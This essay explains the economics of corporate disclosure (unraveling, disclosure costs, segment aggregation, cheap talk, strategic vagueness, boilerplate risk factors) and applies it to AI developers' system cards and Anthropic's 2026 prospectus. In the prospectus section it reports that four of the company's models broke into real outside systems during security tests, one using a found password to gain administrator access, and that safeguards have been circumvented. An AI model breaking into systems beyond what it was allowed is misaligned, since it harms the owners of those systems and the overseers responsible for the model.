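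In this example, a third of the silent businesses are worth more than most of those that disclose, whereas theories of disclosure usually predict that silent companies have bad news. The most valuable businesses still disclose, because investors' good opinion is worth more to them than keeping the rival out. But full disclosure is always a stable outcome in Wagenhofer's model, and for many combinations of costs it is the only one. Suijs shows that adding even a small fixed cost of disclosure rules out full disclosure.

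Segment reporting also lets companies publish a combined figure for several businesses. *Segment reporting to the capital market in the presence of a competitor* (Hayes and Lundholm, 1996) studies this choice. Suppose one business earns 30 and another earns 2. Investors who see only the total of 32 can still value the company reasonably well, but a competitor can't tell which market to enter. If both businesses earned 16, combining the figures would conceal much less. A company worried about competitors therefore has the most to gain from combining the results of its best business with those of a weak one.

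This reasoning applies only if good news for the company is also good news for its competitors. Smith's example of such news is demand for a common product. If a segment is profitable because of an invention that nobody can copy, publishing the profit might scare competitors off, so the company would gladly publish it. Hiding profits is also pointless if competitors will enter the market anyway. Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton found in 1990 that companies disclose everything when entry is cheap or competitors already think the market is attractive.

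Managers may also disclose against their owners' interests. Verrecchia's survey has a model of two competing producers, adapted from Hayes and Lundholm's, which works as follows with simple numbers. The price of a good is 18 when demand is strong and 6 when it is weak, minus the total quantity that the two firms produce. Production is free, strong and weak demand are equally likely, and only one firm knows which it will be. These are that firm's revenues:

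| | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always discloses | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| It never discloses | 49 | 1 | 25 |

The owners should prefer secrecy, because the rival then produces too little when demand is strong. But suppose demand is strong and the manager cares only about today's share price. Without disclosure, investors expect revenue of 25. If the manager discloses, they expect 36, so the share price rises even though actual revenue falls from 49 to 36. Once investors expect managers to do this, they infer weak demand from silence, so staying silent no longer keeps demand secret.

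Managers who merge segments for agency reasons, as Sony's may have done, instead lose most from disclosure when results are bad. They may prefer silence even if it lowers the share price a little, because the owners bear most of that loss. This suggests that companies hide unusually profitable businesses because of competitive worries and unusually poor ones because of agency problems. If the hidden results later become available, researchers can check whether they were unusually good or bad.

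Ding (2026) argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that AI developers also face the two-audience problem, because a warning about a dangerous capability may also reveal to competitors that the developer is ahead.

### A single model of the reasons for silence

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these explanations. In its model, each company has a disclosure cost that it knows and investors don't. The cost can be, for example, an audit fee, a lawsuit or a competitor's reaction. A company with no evidence has an infinite cost because it cannot disclose. A cost can also be negative, which means the company benefits from disclosing.

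A company discloses if its value x, minus its cost c, is at least P, the price that investors put on a silent company. Investors in turn set P at the average value of the companies that keep quiet:

P = average of x among companies for which x < P + c

The older models are special cases of this equation:

| Disclosure cost | Which model it gives |
|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | Unraveling |
| The same positive amount for everyone | Verrecchia's cost threshold |
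| Zero for some companies, infinite for the others | Dye's uncertainty about evidence |
| Dependent on the company's value | Information that a competitor can use |
| Minus infinity for some companies | Mandatory disclosure for those companies |

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that every company may disclose even when disclosure is costly, contrary to common belief. In one of their examples, disasters are so common that a company with bad news is always worth at least 1 more than the average company with worse news. If disclosure costs less than 1, every company will pay to disclose rather than have investors confuse it with the disasters.

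They then test the model on managers' forecasts of annual earnings. Verrecchia's and Dye's models both imply that no company publishes news below the threshold, but real companies often publish bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they hold the news back. Estimates from a sample of 19,060 company-years imply that good news made disclosure only slightly more likely: managers issued a forecast about 34% of the time when earnings matched analysts' expectations, 38% when earnings were one standard deviation better, and 30% when they were one standard deviation worse.

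The estimated penalty for silence is accordingly mild, at 0.11 standard deviations below the average. Disclosure costs vary so much between companies that investors cannot infer much from a missing forecast. About a third of companies have a negative disclosure cost, which would explain why so many publish bad news.

This suggests that silence is stronger evidence of bad news when fewer innocent explanations remain. If a company certainly has a figure, could publish it at little expense, and has no competitor who could use it, a reader has good reason to expect bad news. If the reader knows none of these things, silence is weak evidence. The estimates come from earnings forecasts and may not apply to segment reporting or AI safety tests. They also assume that a company's disclosure cost is unrelated to whether its news is good or bad. When Bertomeu and colleagues drop that assumption, they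 can no longer determine from the data how large the costs are.

### When does a mandate help?

If companies would disclose everything voluntarily because silence looks bad, a law requiring disclosure changes nothing. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) cites a 2017 proof by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica that disclosure requirements have no effect on the possible outcomes when someone gathers evidence openly and can fully prove what they found. A mandate can matter only when something keeps companies from disclosing fully on their own, and whether the mandate helps depends on what is stopping them.

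In these models, a mandate works as a penalty for silence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) notes that studies of mandatory disclosure in effect treat this penalty as infinite. Real penalties are finite, so companies with a legal duty to disclose may still weigh the penalty against the benefit of keeping quiet, as they do in the model in Dye's *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (2013).

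If a company in the cost example also expects to lose an amount s by staying silent, the condition becomes t − c = t/2 − s, so t = 2(c − s). With a disclosure cost of 0.1, an expected penalty of 0.05 cuts the share of silent companies from 20% to 10%, and an expected penalty of 0.1 cuts it to zero. If the regulator catches only one silent company in ten, the fine has to be ten times the disclosure cost to end silence.

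Forcing silent companies to disclose may still not be worth the cost. Investors in the cost example already value these companies correctly on average. Requiring the lowest 20% to disclose makes each of them spend 0.1, and otherwise only moves money between the companies worth more than 0.1 and those worth less. The mandate is worth its cost only if someone can use the information to make a better decision, such as closing a failing business or protecting themselves from a danger.

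If disclosure hurts a company by increasing competition, somebody else may gain what the company loses. In the example with the rival, the average business ends up with 0.45 under partial silence and 0.35 under full disclosure. Shareholders would therefore oppose a mandate, but customers might well benefit from the extra competition.

Mandates look most useful when companies with bad news can pass as companies with no evidence. Disclosure is free in that model, so a mandate wastes nothing. It also helps companies that have no evidence, whose valuation rises from 0.41 to 0.5 once nobody suspects them of hiding bad news. However, the regulator must be able to find out which companies have evidence, and companies may respond to a mandate by not gathering any.

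*How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes an extreme version of this, which Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1985. When disclosure is voluntary, the seller tests the product and publishes the result, because buyers would suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad one. When the law requires the seller to publish any test result, the seller runs no test, because buyers then know that a silent seller has no result to hide. A law that made AI developers publish all their tests for dangerous capabilities, without requiring them to run any, would create the same incentive not to test.

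Outside testers could make it harder to hide results, but they can also have unwelcome effects. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* finds that adding a source of information always helps the audience when concealment is costly, partly because existing sources then disclose more, but can leave the audience worse off when disclosure is costly.

Segment rules can reduce what investors learn. *Corporate Responses to Segment Disclosure Requirements* (Sridharan, 1996) models an established company that wants to keep a rival out of its market. Without a segment rule, the company may publish information useful to investors because it can obscure the sensitive parts with irrelevant information. Under a segment rule, it may instead merge the sensitive figures with other useful ones to deter the rival, so investors lose information that the company would otherwise have volunteered. This can happen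 only if the rule lets the company decide what to combine.

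## Why would a company answer vaguely instead of staying silent?

Suppose an AI developer tests its chatbot with 100 requests for help with weapons, and the safeguards stop 62 of them. The developer could leave the test out of the system card, or publish a false figure such as 92. It could write that the safeguards "stopped most attacks", which is true but would also be true if they had stopped 51 or 99. Or it could publish accurate results for thirty overlapping kinds of attack, from which a reader could work out the 62 with enough effort.

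Silence looks bad to readers who know that the developer ran the test, and may be illegal if an answer is required. A false figure can lead to a lawsuit. Vague and needlessly complex answers reduce both risks. Strategic vagueness means saying something true but imprecise because a precise statement would harm the speaker more.

### When nobody can check the answer

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when readers cannot check statements, only vague ones may be credible. Economists call unverifiable statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them.

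Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers want to estimate it accurately, while the seller wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. If buyers believed exact claims, a seller whose product had a quality of 0.5 would claim 0.6. Buyers would learn to subtract 0.1, so the seller would claim 0.7, and so on until exact claims meant nothing.

The seller can still credibly describe the quality as "low" or "high" if the dividing line, t, is in the right place. Buyers who hear "low" estimate t/2, and buyers who hear "high" estimate (1 + t)/2. A seller exactly at t must be indifferent between the two words, so the estimate it wants, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

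t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

Buyers therefore estimate quality at 0.15 or 0.65. A seller with quality of 0.2 wants buyers to estimate 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low".

With a bias of b, the line is at 0.5 − 2b. It reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or above the seller cannot convey anything. A smaller bias allows more detail. With a bias of 0.05, for example, the seller can credibly use three categories, with lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. Buyers might still ignore everything the seller tells them, which is a stable outcome at any bias in this model.

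If an AI developer wants a risk to look 0.1 lower than it is, the line between "low" and "high" moves to 0.7. The developer reports every risk below 0.7 as "low", so a risk of 0.65 gets the same description as a risk near zero. "High" is more informative because it covers only the top 30% of the scale. A developer that wants the lowest possible estimate, whatever the true risk, would always report "low", so readers would learn nothing from the report.

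Vagueness is bad for the company too. Readers allow for the company's bias, so their estimates are correct on average but less accurate than they could be. The company would do better if an auditor could confirm the exact number.

### When the answer must be true

If outsiders can check a claim, the sender can still choose how broad to make it. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives the example of a college that ranks tenth and calls itself a "top 10" college. A college that ranked fourth could have called itself "top five", so a sceptical reader should take "top 10" to mean tenth. In general, readers should assume the worst value the statement allows, because a sender with a better value could have made a stronger claim. The same logic discourages silence, because readers should assume the worst of a sender who says nothing. If a developer reports that "fewer than 5%"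 of attacks succeeded, a sceptic should assume a number just below 5%.

Some readers instead take the middle of the range. Suppose a sender has a score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, and wants readers to guess as high as possible:

| Message | Trusting reader's guess | Sceptical reader's guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 |
| "2" | 2 | 2 |
| "2 to 5" | 3.5 | 2 |

The vague message works better for the sender than silence, whether readers are trusting or sceptical. It also works better than the exact score with trusting readers, and no worse with sceptics. So a sender who doesn't know which kind of reader it has should be vague.

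### What people did in the laboratory

*Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) studied whether people prefer vagueness to lying. Two players decided in turn whether to contribute to a shared project, and only the leader, who moved first, knew whether its value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both players gained if both contributed, but each gained more if only the other did. The leader therefore wanted to hide an intermediate value. When messages had to be precise, leaders often lied by exaggerating the value. When messages could be vague, leaders with an intermediate value used vague ones instead. Vagueness should have revealed the intermediate value, because leaders with a low or high value had no need to be vague, but the other players did not seem to notice.

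*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, describes an experiment in which senders could reveal a secret number to readers or withhold it, but could not lie about it. Senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, and readers guessed too high when senders withheld the number. Readers guessed better when they learned the true number after every round, and senders then moved towards full disclosure.

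Deversi and colleagues compared silence with vagueness, using the 0 to 5 scale above. They had 158 people in Munich play 15 rounds each, as either senders or readers. About half played a version where senders could give any range that included their true score, and in the other version senders had to give the exact score or say nothing.

Senders who could be vague mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Those with a score of 3, for example, most often sent "3 to 5". When readers saw a range or nothing, their average guess was 25% of the way up the range of possible scores, while the true score averaged 13%. The average guess was about halfway between the bottom, which a fully sceptical reader would guess, and the middle, which a fully trusting reader would guess. With practice, it fell from 32% in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high.

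Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of readers as sophisticated because they hardly ever guessed the exact middle. Requiring exact scores reduced the other readers' errors by about 0.25 points on the scale. Sophisticated readers may have become slightly less accurate, because senders disclosed something only 51.5% of the time instead of 75%, but this effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall improvement across both groups was also statistically uncertain, except when the analysis left out senders who played badly.

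Readers seem to find it harder to learn to see through complexity than silence. In an experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could have the computer split it into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. Readers had 60 seconds to guess the total. The main sessions had 294 participants, who each played 30 rounds and switched between the two roles.

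Senders used more than five numbers over half the time. They tended to report secret numbers of 8 or more simply and to hide those of 3 or less in long sums. Readers guessed too high when the secret number was low or middling, and they kept doing so in the second half of the session even though they learned the secret number after every round.

In the 2018 version of *Complex Disclosure*, Jin and colleagues argued that readers knew senders used long sums to hide low numbers but were overconfident in their own arithmetic. The published abstract is more cautious and allows that readers may have been naive about senders' motives. This matters for policy because a warning that companies hide bad news in long documents would help naive readers but not overconfident ones.

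Participants in these experiments had little money at stake, and most soon found out whether they had guessed correctly. Professional analysts are probably more sceptical, but someone who reads a system card may never learn whether a vague sentence hid something. The evidence from real investors is mixed. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes a study of more than 60,000 American earnings calls. Heavy use of hopeful but unquantified statements about the future was associated with a worse reaction from investors, though they saw through the vagueness only gradually.

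### Boilerplate in annual reports

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in a section of the annual report called "risk factors". A company must therefore write something, but it can largely choose the wording. Investors often complain about boilerplate, meaning standard warnings that would fit almost any company.

*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, 2016) measured how specific each company's risk factors were by using software to count names, places, dates and amounts as a share of all the words. The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better at assessing those companies' underlying risk. This suggests that specific warnings give investors information they can use, although companies that write specifically may differ in other ways.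 The measure is fairly crude, since a sentence that lists six regulators by name would score well without telling investors much.

Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang found in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019) that investors reacted less to disclosed risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis than before. One possible reason is that companies added warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, whether or not the risks were serious. Jin and colleagues cite figures showing that the average annual report also grew, from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013.

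A long disclosure doesn't prove that a company is hiding something, since a complicated business takes longer to describe. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) argues that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform. It finds that complexity doesn't always rise as results get worse, as it would if managers used it only to hide bad news.

### The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

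Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus has about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Some passages in Anthropic's filing are specific enough for evidence to prove them wrong. Mills highlights an account of hacking by Anthropic's models, and *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) picks out several figures. The broader warnings below come from *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026).

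| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Could evidence prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Four of its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and one used a password it had found to gain administrator access | Yes, computer logs could |
| Rule-breaking customers | They provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | Yes, billing and usage records could |
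| Computing costs | Payments to SpaceX may reach $3.1 billion a month | Yes, the contract could |
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing them | Partly, but "meaningful" is open to interpretation |
| Safeguards | They "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Hardly, because it gives no frequency |
| Existential risk | People inside and outside the company worry that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Hardly, because it reports only a concern |

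Even a precise figure can, like an over-aggregated segment, combine things that readers would like to see separately. According to Fried, some outside experts think that much of the 5% to 7% comes from distillation, or querying a model on a huge scale to train another one. Distillation mainly threatens Anthropic's business, while hacking with the model threatens other people, and a single total does not show how much revenue comes from each.

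Anthropic's system cards are more precise about weapons than its prospectus, because they place named models above or below set thresholds. The prospectus's sentence on existential risk gives no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks that Anthropic is playing down the danger. Mills calls the same document unusually candid, which is true by the standards of prospectuses, but it is vaguer than Amodei has been in public.

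Some of this vagueness may be honest. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way an accountant measures revenue, and an exact figure could make readers too confident in it. Deversi and colleagues make a similar point about rules that force precision. But uncertainty is a poor excuse for vagueness about how often attackers got past the safeguards, because a developer can count the cases it knows about.

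### Why lawyers like both warnings and vagueness

The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states, but investors can sue a company under the Securities Act of 1933 if its prospectus misstates or omits an important fact. If the shares later fall because of a risk the company omitted, the omission may help the investors' case. An extra warning does the company little harm, particularly if its competitors give the same one, so its lawyers have much more reason to add warnings than to remove them.

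Liability also encourages companies to admit past failures, at least in general terms. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed even though it had already found a flaw that exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. A company may therefore mislead investors if it warns only that something "could" happen when it already has. This is probably why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented and may be again.

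But the same liability makes it risky to give details. If a developer writes that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks, it has to be able to defend the number, keep it up to date and explain any later test that gives 90%. People harmed by the model could also quote the number in their own lawsuits. A developer that writes only that its safeguards "may fail" avoids these problems.

Courts and regulators may reward boilerplate. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), by Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu, found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticise longer, more standardised risk disclosures. The SEC has tried to discourage long, generic disclosures. Since 2020 it has required companies to put generic risks at the end of the risk factor section, under their own heading, and to add a summary of no more than two pages if the section is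 longer than 15 pages.

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talking about existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. That liability makes the account of the hacking incidents more credible, because investors could sue if it were false. It adds much less credibility to the sentence on existential risk, which reports that some people are concerned and would be true whether the danger was large or small.

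The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter many investors. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Investors may have skipped the warnings, or already known about the dangers from Anthropic's earlier statements. Or they may have reasoned that refusing to buy the shares would not protect them from a catastrophe.

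## What does the evidence show about managers' reasons for merging segments?

A company that merges a business into a larger segment does not publish that business's profits, which could help show whether managers were hiding a success from competitors or a failure from shareholders. Outsiders may not even know the business exists.

Fraud cases occasionally reveal results that a company had hidden. In early 2001 the energy company Enron moved much of its retail business into its wholesale segment. The SEC alleged that this concealed hundreds of millions of dollars of losses in a business that Enron had promoted heavily (Alfonso, Hollie and Yu, 2012, *Managers' Segment Financial Reporting Choice*). But the Enron case provides little evidence about the many companies that merge segments within the rules. Researchers have studied those companies using lists of the industries in which companies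 operate, figures that a new accounting standard made companies restate, and confidential government records.

### Hiding businesses that face little competition

*The association between competition and managers' business segment reporting decisions* (Harris, 1998) compared the industries in which companies operated with the segments they reported under SFAS 14, the standard in force until 1997. If a company made paint and glass but reported no glass segment, its glass business had to be inside another segment. Harris examined whether businesses without their own segment tended to be in industries with weak competition.

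One way to measure competition is the share of an industry's sales that goes to its four largest firms. Another is how long unusually high profits last. Suppose that firms normally earn 10% on their assets and that firms in two industries earn 20% this year. If those in the first industry earn 18% next year and those in the second earn 12%, competitors have removed a fifth of the extra profit in the first and four fifths in the second. Firms in the first industry therefore have more extra profit to protect.

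Harris found that companies were less likely to report operations in less competitive industries as separate segments. This fits the proprietary cost explanation, since disclosing high profits in those industries might attract new competitors.

Harris's evidence is limited because it covers the industry but not the hidden business's own results. A company can do badly in an industry where everyone else makes money, and its managers would find that especially embarrassing. So a missing segment in an industry with little competition might conceal either high profits or unusually poor results.

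### What a new standard forced companies to reveal

SFAS 131 gave researchers a way to see some of the hidden results. When companies adopted it, they had to restate earlier years using the new segments, so investors could compare two accounts of the same company in the same year. Here is an invented example, in which companies in both industries normally earn 10% on sales:

| 1997 results | Sales | Profit | Profit as a share of sales |
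|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported: one segment | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| As restated: business A | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| As restated: business B | 250 | 45 | 18% |

The original figures combined a very good business (B) with a very poor one (A), which made the company look ordinary. The figures alone do not show which business the managers wanted to hide, because they would have merged the two whether they feared competition for B or questions about A.

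Investors may also have little reason to punish such a company for merging segments, since they can still value it as a whole from the total profit of 50. In the model in *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm* (Arya, Frimor and Mittendorf, 2010), unraveling makes a company reveal its overall performance, but not necessarily that of each segment. If the segments are similar enough and the company would have liked to commit to secrecy in advance, it publishes a combined figure.

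Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, studied companies that had reported a single segment until SFAS 131 made them report more. They chose this group because single-segment companies probably had the strongest reasons to withhold information. IBM, for example, went from one reported segment to seven under SFAS 131, as Berger and Hann (2003) note in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131*.

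Botosan and Stanford found that the companies had been hiding profitable segments in industries less competitive than their main one. They found no evidence that the companies had merged segments to cover up poor performance. Merging had made the companies look worse than their competitors when they were not. Managers who wanted to flatter their own record would be unlikely to choose that result, so this is fairly good evidence for the proprietary motive.

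Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann used the same change of standard but reached a different conclusion in *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007). They collected companies' restated segments by hand and compared them with the segments originally reported. They then looked at each segment's abnormal profit, which is how far its profitability is above or below the norm for its industry. In the invented example, abnormal profit is −8 percentage points for business A and +8 for business B.

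A segment's profit needs to be compared with its industry's because a 5% margin would be poor for a software company and good for a supermarket. According to Alfonso and colleagues' summary, Berger and Hann mainly found that companies with high agency costs had not been disclosing segments with low abnormal profits, which supports the agency explanation. The evidence was mixed on whether companies had withheld segments with high abnormal profits to protect them from competitors.

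The agency problem is often cross-subsidy. Suppose a chief executive spends 40 of the 45 that business B earns on expanding business A, because A was the chief executive's idea. Shareholders who saw only the combined profit of 50 would have no obvious reason to object, but if they saw each business's results, they might object that the money would earn more in B or if it were returned to them.

However, the change of standard exposed only the businesses that companies could no longer hide. Managers who most wanted to conceal a failing division may have kept it merged under SFAS 131 too, for example by changing which reports the chief executive received. Both studies would omit such divisions and so make the hidden businesses look healthier than they were.

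### Comparing published segments with Census records

Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011), in *Discretionary disclosure in financial reporting*, avoided this problem by using data on individual plants that companies had given the US Census Bureau. The Bureau collects this data for economic statistics and keeps each company's answers confidential. Researchers who get permission to use the records can see the operations that a company merged in its public accounts, even if no later standard forced the company to reveal them.

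To compare plants with reported segments, Bens and colleagues grouped each company's plants by four-digit SIC code, an official industry classification, and called each group a "pseudo-segment". They then checked whether the company reported each pseudo-segment as a separate segment or merged it into another.

Here is how the method would work for an invented company with six plants and two published segments, "Tyres" and "Coatings":

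| Plants | SIC industry | Pseudo-segment | Where it appears in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3011, tyres and inner tubes | Tyres | In its own segment, "Tyres" |
| One | 3052, rubber and plastic hoses and belts | Hoses | Merged into "Tyres" |
| Two | 2851, paints and similar products | Paints | In its own segment, "Coatings" |

A researcher with the Census records would see three businesses here where an investor would see two. With data on many companies, the researcher can look for traits that the merged pseudo-segments share and the separately reported ones lack.

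Bens and colleagues found that companies were more likely to merge a pseudo-segment when reporting it separately would have carried higher agency or proprietary costs. They were also more likely to merge one when the characteristics of the company and the pseudo-segment gave managers more discretion under the segment rules. The hose business above, for instance, would be much easier to merge if it were too small to meet any of the 10% thresholds.

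Bens and colleagues found that both agency and proprietary costs made merging segments more likely in companies that reported several segments, but they found no evidence of an agency motive in companies that reported only one.

This is surprising at first, because reporting a single segment hides the most, so a suspicious investor might expect the worst managers to do it. One possible reason is that single-segment companies tend to be less diversified, so their managers have fewer chances to support a weak division with a strong one's profits. An agency motive may also exist in these companies but have been too weak or rare for the tests to detect.

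The study relies on plant records, which are a good guide to manufacturers but a poor one to software, consulting or research businesses, which may have no plants. Industry codes also may not match how a company is run. If the managers of the invented company oversee tyres and hoses together, the accounting standard allows, and may require, a single segment for both. A merged pseudo-segment therefore does not prove that managers exercised discretion, let alone abused it. The evidence of motive is that, across companies, merging is more common where separate figures would do more harm to managers or the business.

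The Bureau's confidentiality rules also limit how the results can be used, because researchers may publish statistical patterns but not reveal which company hid which business. Investors learned from Bens and colleagues that some merged segments conceal poor results, but they could not find out whether any company they owned shares in had done this.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies probably disagree partly because they looked at different companies. Botosan and Stanford looked only at companies that had reported one segment, and found that these were protecting profitable businesses. Bens and colleagues also found no agency motive in single-segment companies, but found one in companies with several segments. These two results are consistent, and the agency motive that Berger and Hann found need not contradict either.

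Another part comes from how researchers measure proprietary costs. They cannot directly observe how much a competitor would gain from a company's figures, so many use industry concentration instead. This is a doubtful substitute even when the data are perfect. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* points out that, in theory, concentration can go with either higher or lower proprietary costs, depending for example on whether a company faces existing competitors or the threat of new ones. A company that dominates its market may have a lot to lose if its profits attract newcomers, but it may have nothing to lose if newcomers cannot enter.

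Many researchers calculated concentration from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. It leaves out private competitors, so the results can greatly overstate concentration. In a hypothetical industry with total sales of 1,000, two listed companies sell 150 and 100, and thirty private companies sell 25 each. A researcher who uses only listed companies would conclude that the four largest firms have 100% of the market, because the data include only two firms. The four largest firms actually have 30%.

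In *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data*, Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2009) compared Compustat measures of industry concentration with Census measures, which include private companies, and found a correlation of only 0.13. When they substituted the Census measures in several important earlier studies, the significant results for concentration disappeared. One reason was that the Compustat measures partly reflected whether an industry was in decline.

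Economists at the Federal Reserve (2023) explain that Compustat remains popular because its sales figures are available at least once a year and almost immediately, while official concentration data appear less often and later. In their charts, the Census figures for industries range from nearly zero to 100%, while many of the Compustat figures are 100%, as in the invented example.

Better data strengthen the case that competition affects disclosure. *Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2014) used Census measures of concentration and found that companies in more concentrated industries published earnings forecasts less often and for shorter periods ahead. Analysts also rated these companies' disclosure lower. This agrees with Harris's finding about segments, but neither finding shows why managers in concentrated industries disclose less. They may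 be protecting high profits from competitors, or they may be under so little competitive pressure that they have become complacent and would rather not explain themselves.

Researchers cannot fully determine managers' motives by counting private competitors either. Akamah, in *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*, examines companies that refuse to name their largest customers, using sales data on more than a million private American firms. A company with many private competitors can complain that it has to publish information while they do not. But it might also be refusing in order to hide unfavourable news, so Akamah argues that secrecy in such an industry does not by itself prove that disclosure would be costly.

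Other studies find support for one or both motives, without settling how large each is:

- Huang, Wang and Etteredge (2011), in *Strategic revelation of differences in segment earnings growth*, looked at how much the growth of earnings differed between a company's reported segments. Companies with higher proprietary or agency costs revealed smaller differences, and companies that relied more on outside finance revealed larger ones.
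- Nichols and Street (2007), in *The Relationship Between Competition and Business Segment Reporting Decisions*, studied companies under the international standard IAS 14 after it adopted a management approach. Companies that earned more than their industry's average were less likely to report a business separately, which suggests that they were protecting profits.
- Alfonso and colleagues found that companies with higher agency costs were less likely to report any gap between the segments' total profit and the whole company's. They suspect that managers were avoiding detail. But a company also has no gap if it simply allocates all its costs to segments, as SpaceX did with its operating costs in 2025, so this is weaker evidence than the profits of a hidden business.

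### Were companies telling the truth about competitors?

When the FASB proposed SFAS 131, many companies wrote to object that the new segment figures would help their competitors. In *Proprietary Costs and Corporate Lobbying Against Changes in Mandatory Disclosure*, Ying Zhou tested whether they were right. If the objection was an excuse, these companies should have been hiding poorly performing divisions, and disclosing more should not have harmed their business.

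The FASB weakened its proposal before adopting it, so some of the companies that had objected could keep their old segments while others had to change them. Because they had all made the same complaint, the companies that kept their segments are a useful comparison group. For example, if profitability fell by 3 percentage points at companies that had to change and by 1 point at those that did not, Zhou's method would attribute the 2-point difference to disclosure.

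After SFAS 131 took effect, the companies that had to change their segment reporting saw slower sales growth and lower profit margins, as one would expect if competitors had used the new figures. As Zhou explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?* (2022), companies with unusually high margins seemed to accept lower ones to keep their customers. Other companies' margins fell less, but they lost more market share.

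The objectors also tended to be profitable and growing, to face strong competition, and to be less likely to allocate money inefficiently between divisions, which suggests they were not badly run. Their share prices fell around the time of the proposal. The prices would probably have risen if shareholders had expected the new figures mainly to expose bad managers.

Companies that had not written letters themselves were harmed in the same way if their industry association had complained about competitors. Where the association had not complained, companies that had to change their segments did no worse than others.

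The companies were not randomly assigned to change their segments, so those that could keep the old ones may have differed in ways that affected their later performance. Zhou found that the decline began only after SFAS 131 took effect, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

*Proprietary Costs, Agency Costs, and the Heterogeneity in the Economic Consequences*, a 2018 conference paper on the same lobbying, also looked at companies that opposed SFAS 131 without mentioning competitors. After they had to comply, these companies performed better and allocated money between divisions more efficiently. This suggests that their managers had been hiding problems that shareholders could help to fix.

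In this case, a company's stated reason was a fairly good guide to its real one. But the FASB was not offering individual exemptions to companies that mentioned competitors. If a rule did so, managers with a failing division would have an obvious reason to mention them too. Such claims may therefore be less reliable under a rule that rewards them than this evidence suggests.

Even if managers are right that disclosure would help competitors, that does not settle whether the public should see the figures. The lower margins that Zhou found were a loss for shareholders, but some of the money may have gone to customers through lower prices. Disclosure may also reduce innovation. In *Breaking it Down*, Berger and co-authors found evidence that companies withhold a breakdown of their cost of sales to protect cheaper ways of making things. In their survey experiment, managers of 1,257 listed American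 companies indicated that they would invest less in such improvements if they had to publish the breakdown.

### Who can check the reason?

A company that says "competitors would benefit" may be telling the truth and also hiding poor results. In the invented example with businesses A and B, merging them into one segment hides an 18% profit margin from competitors but also conceals a 2% margin. To judge the company's reason, an outsider would need the results of both businesses and information about competitors that publish no accounts.

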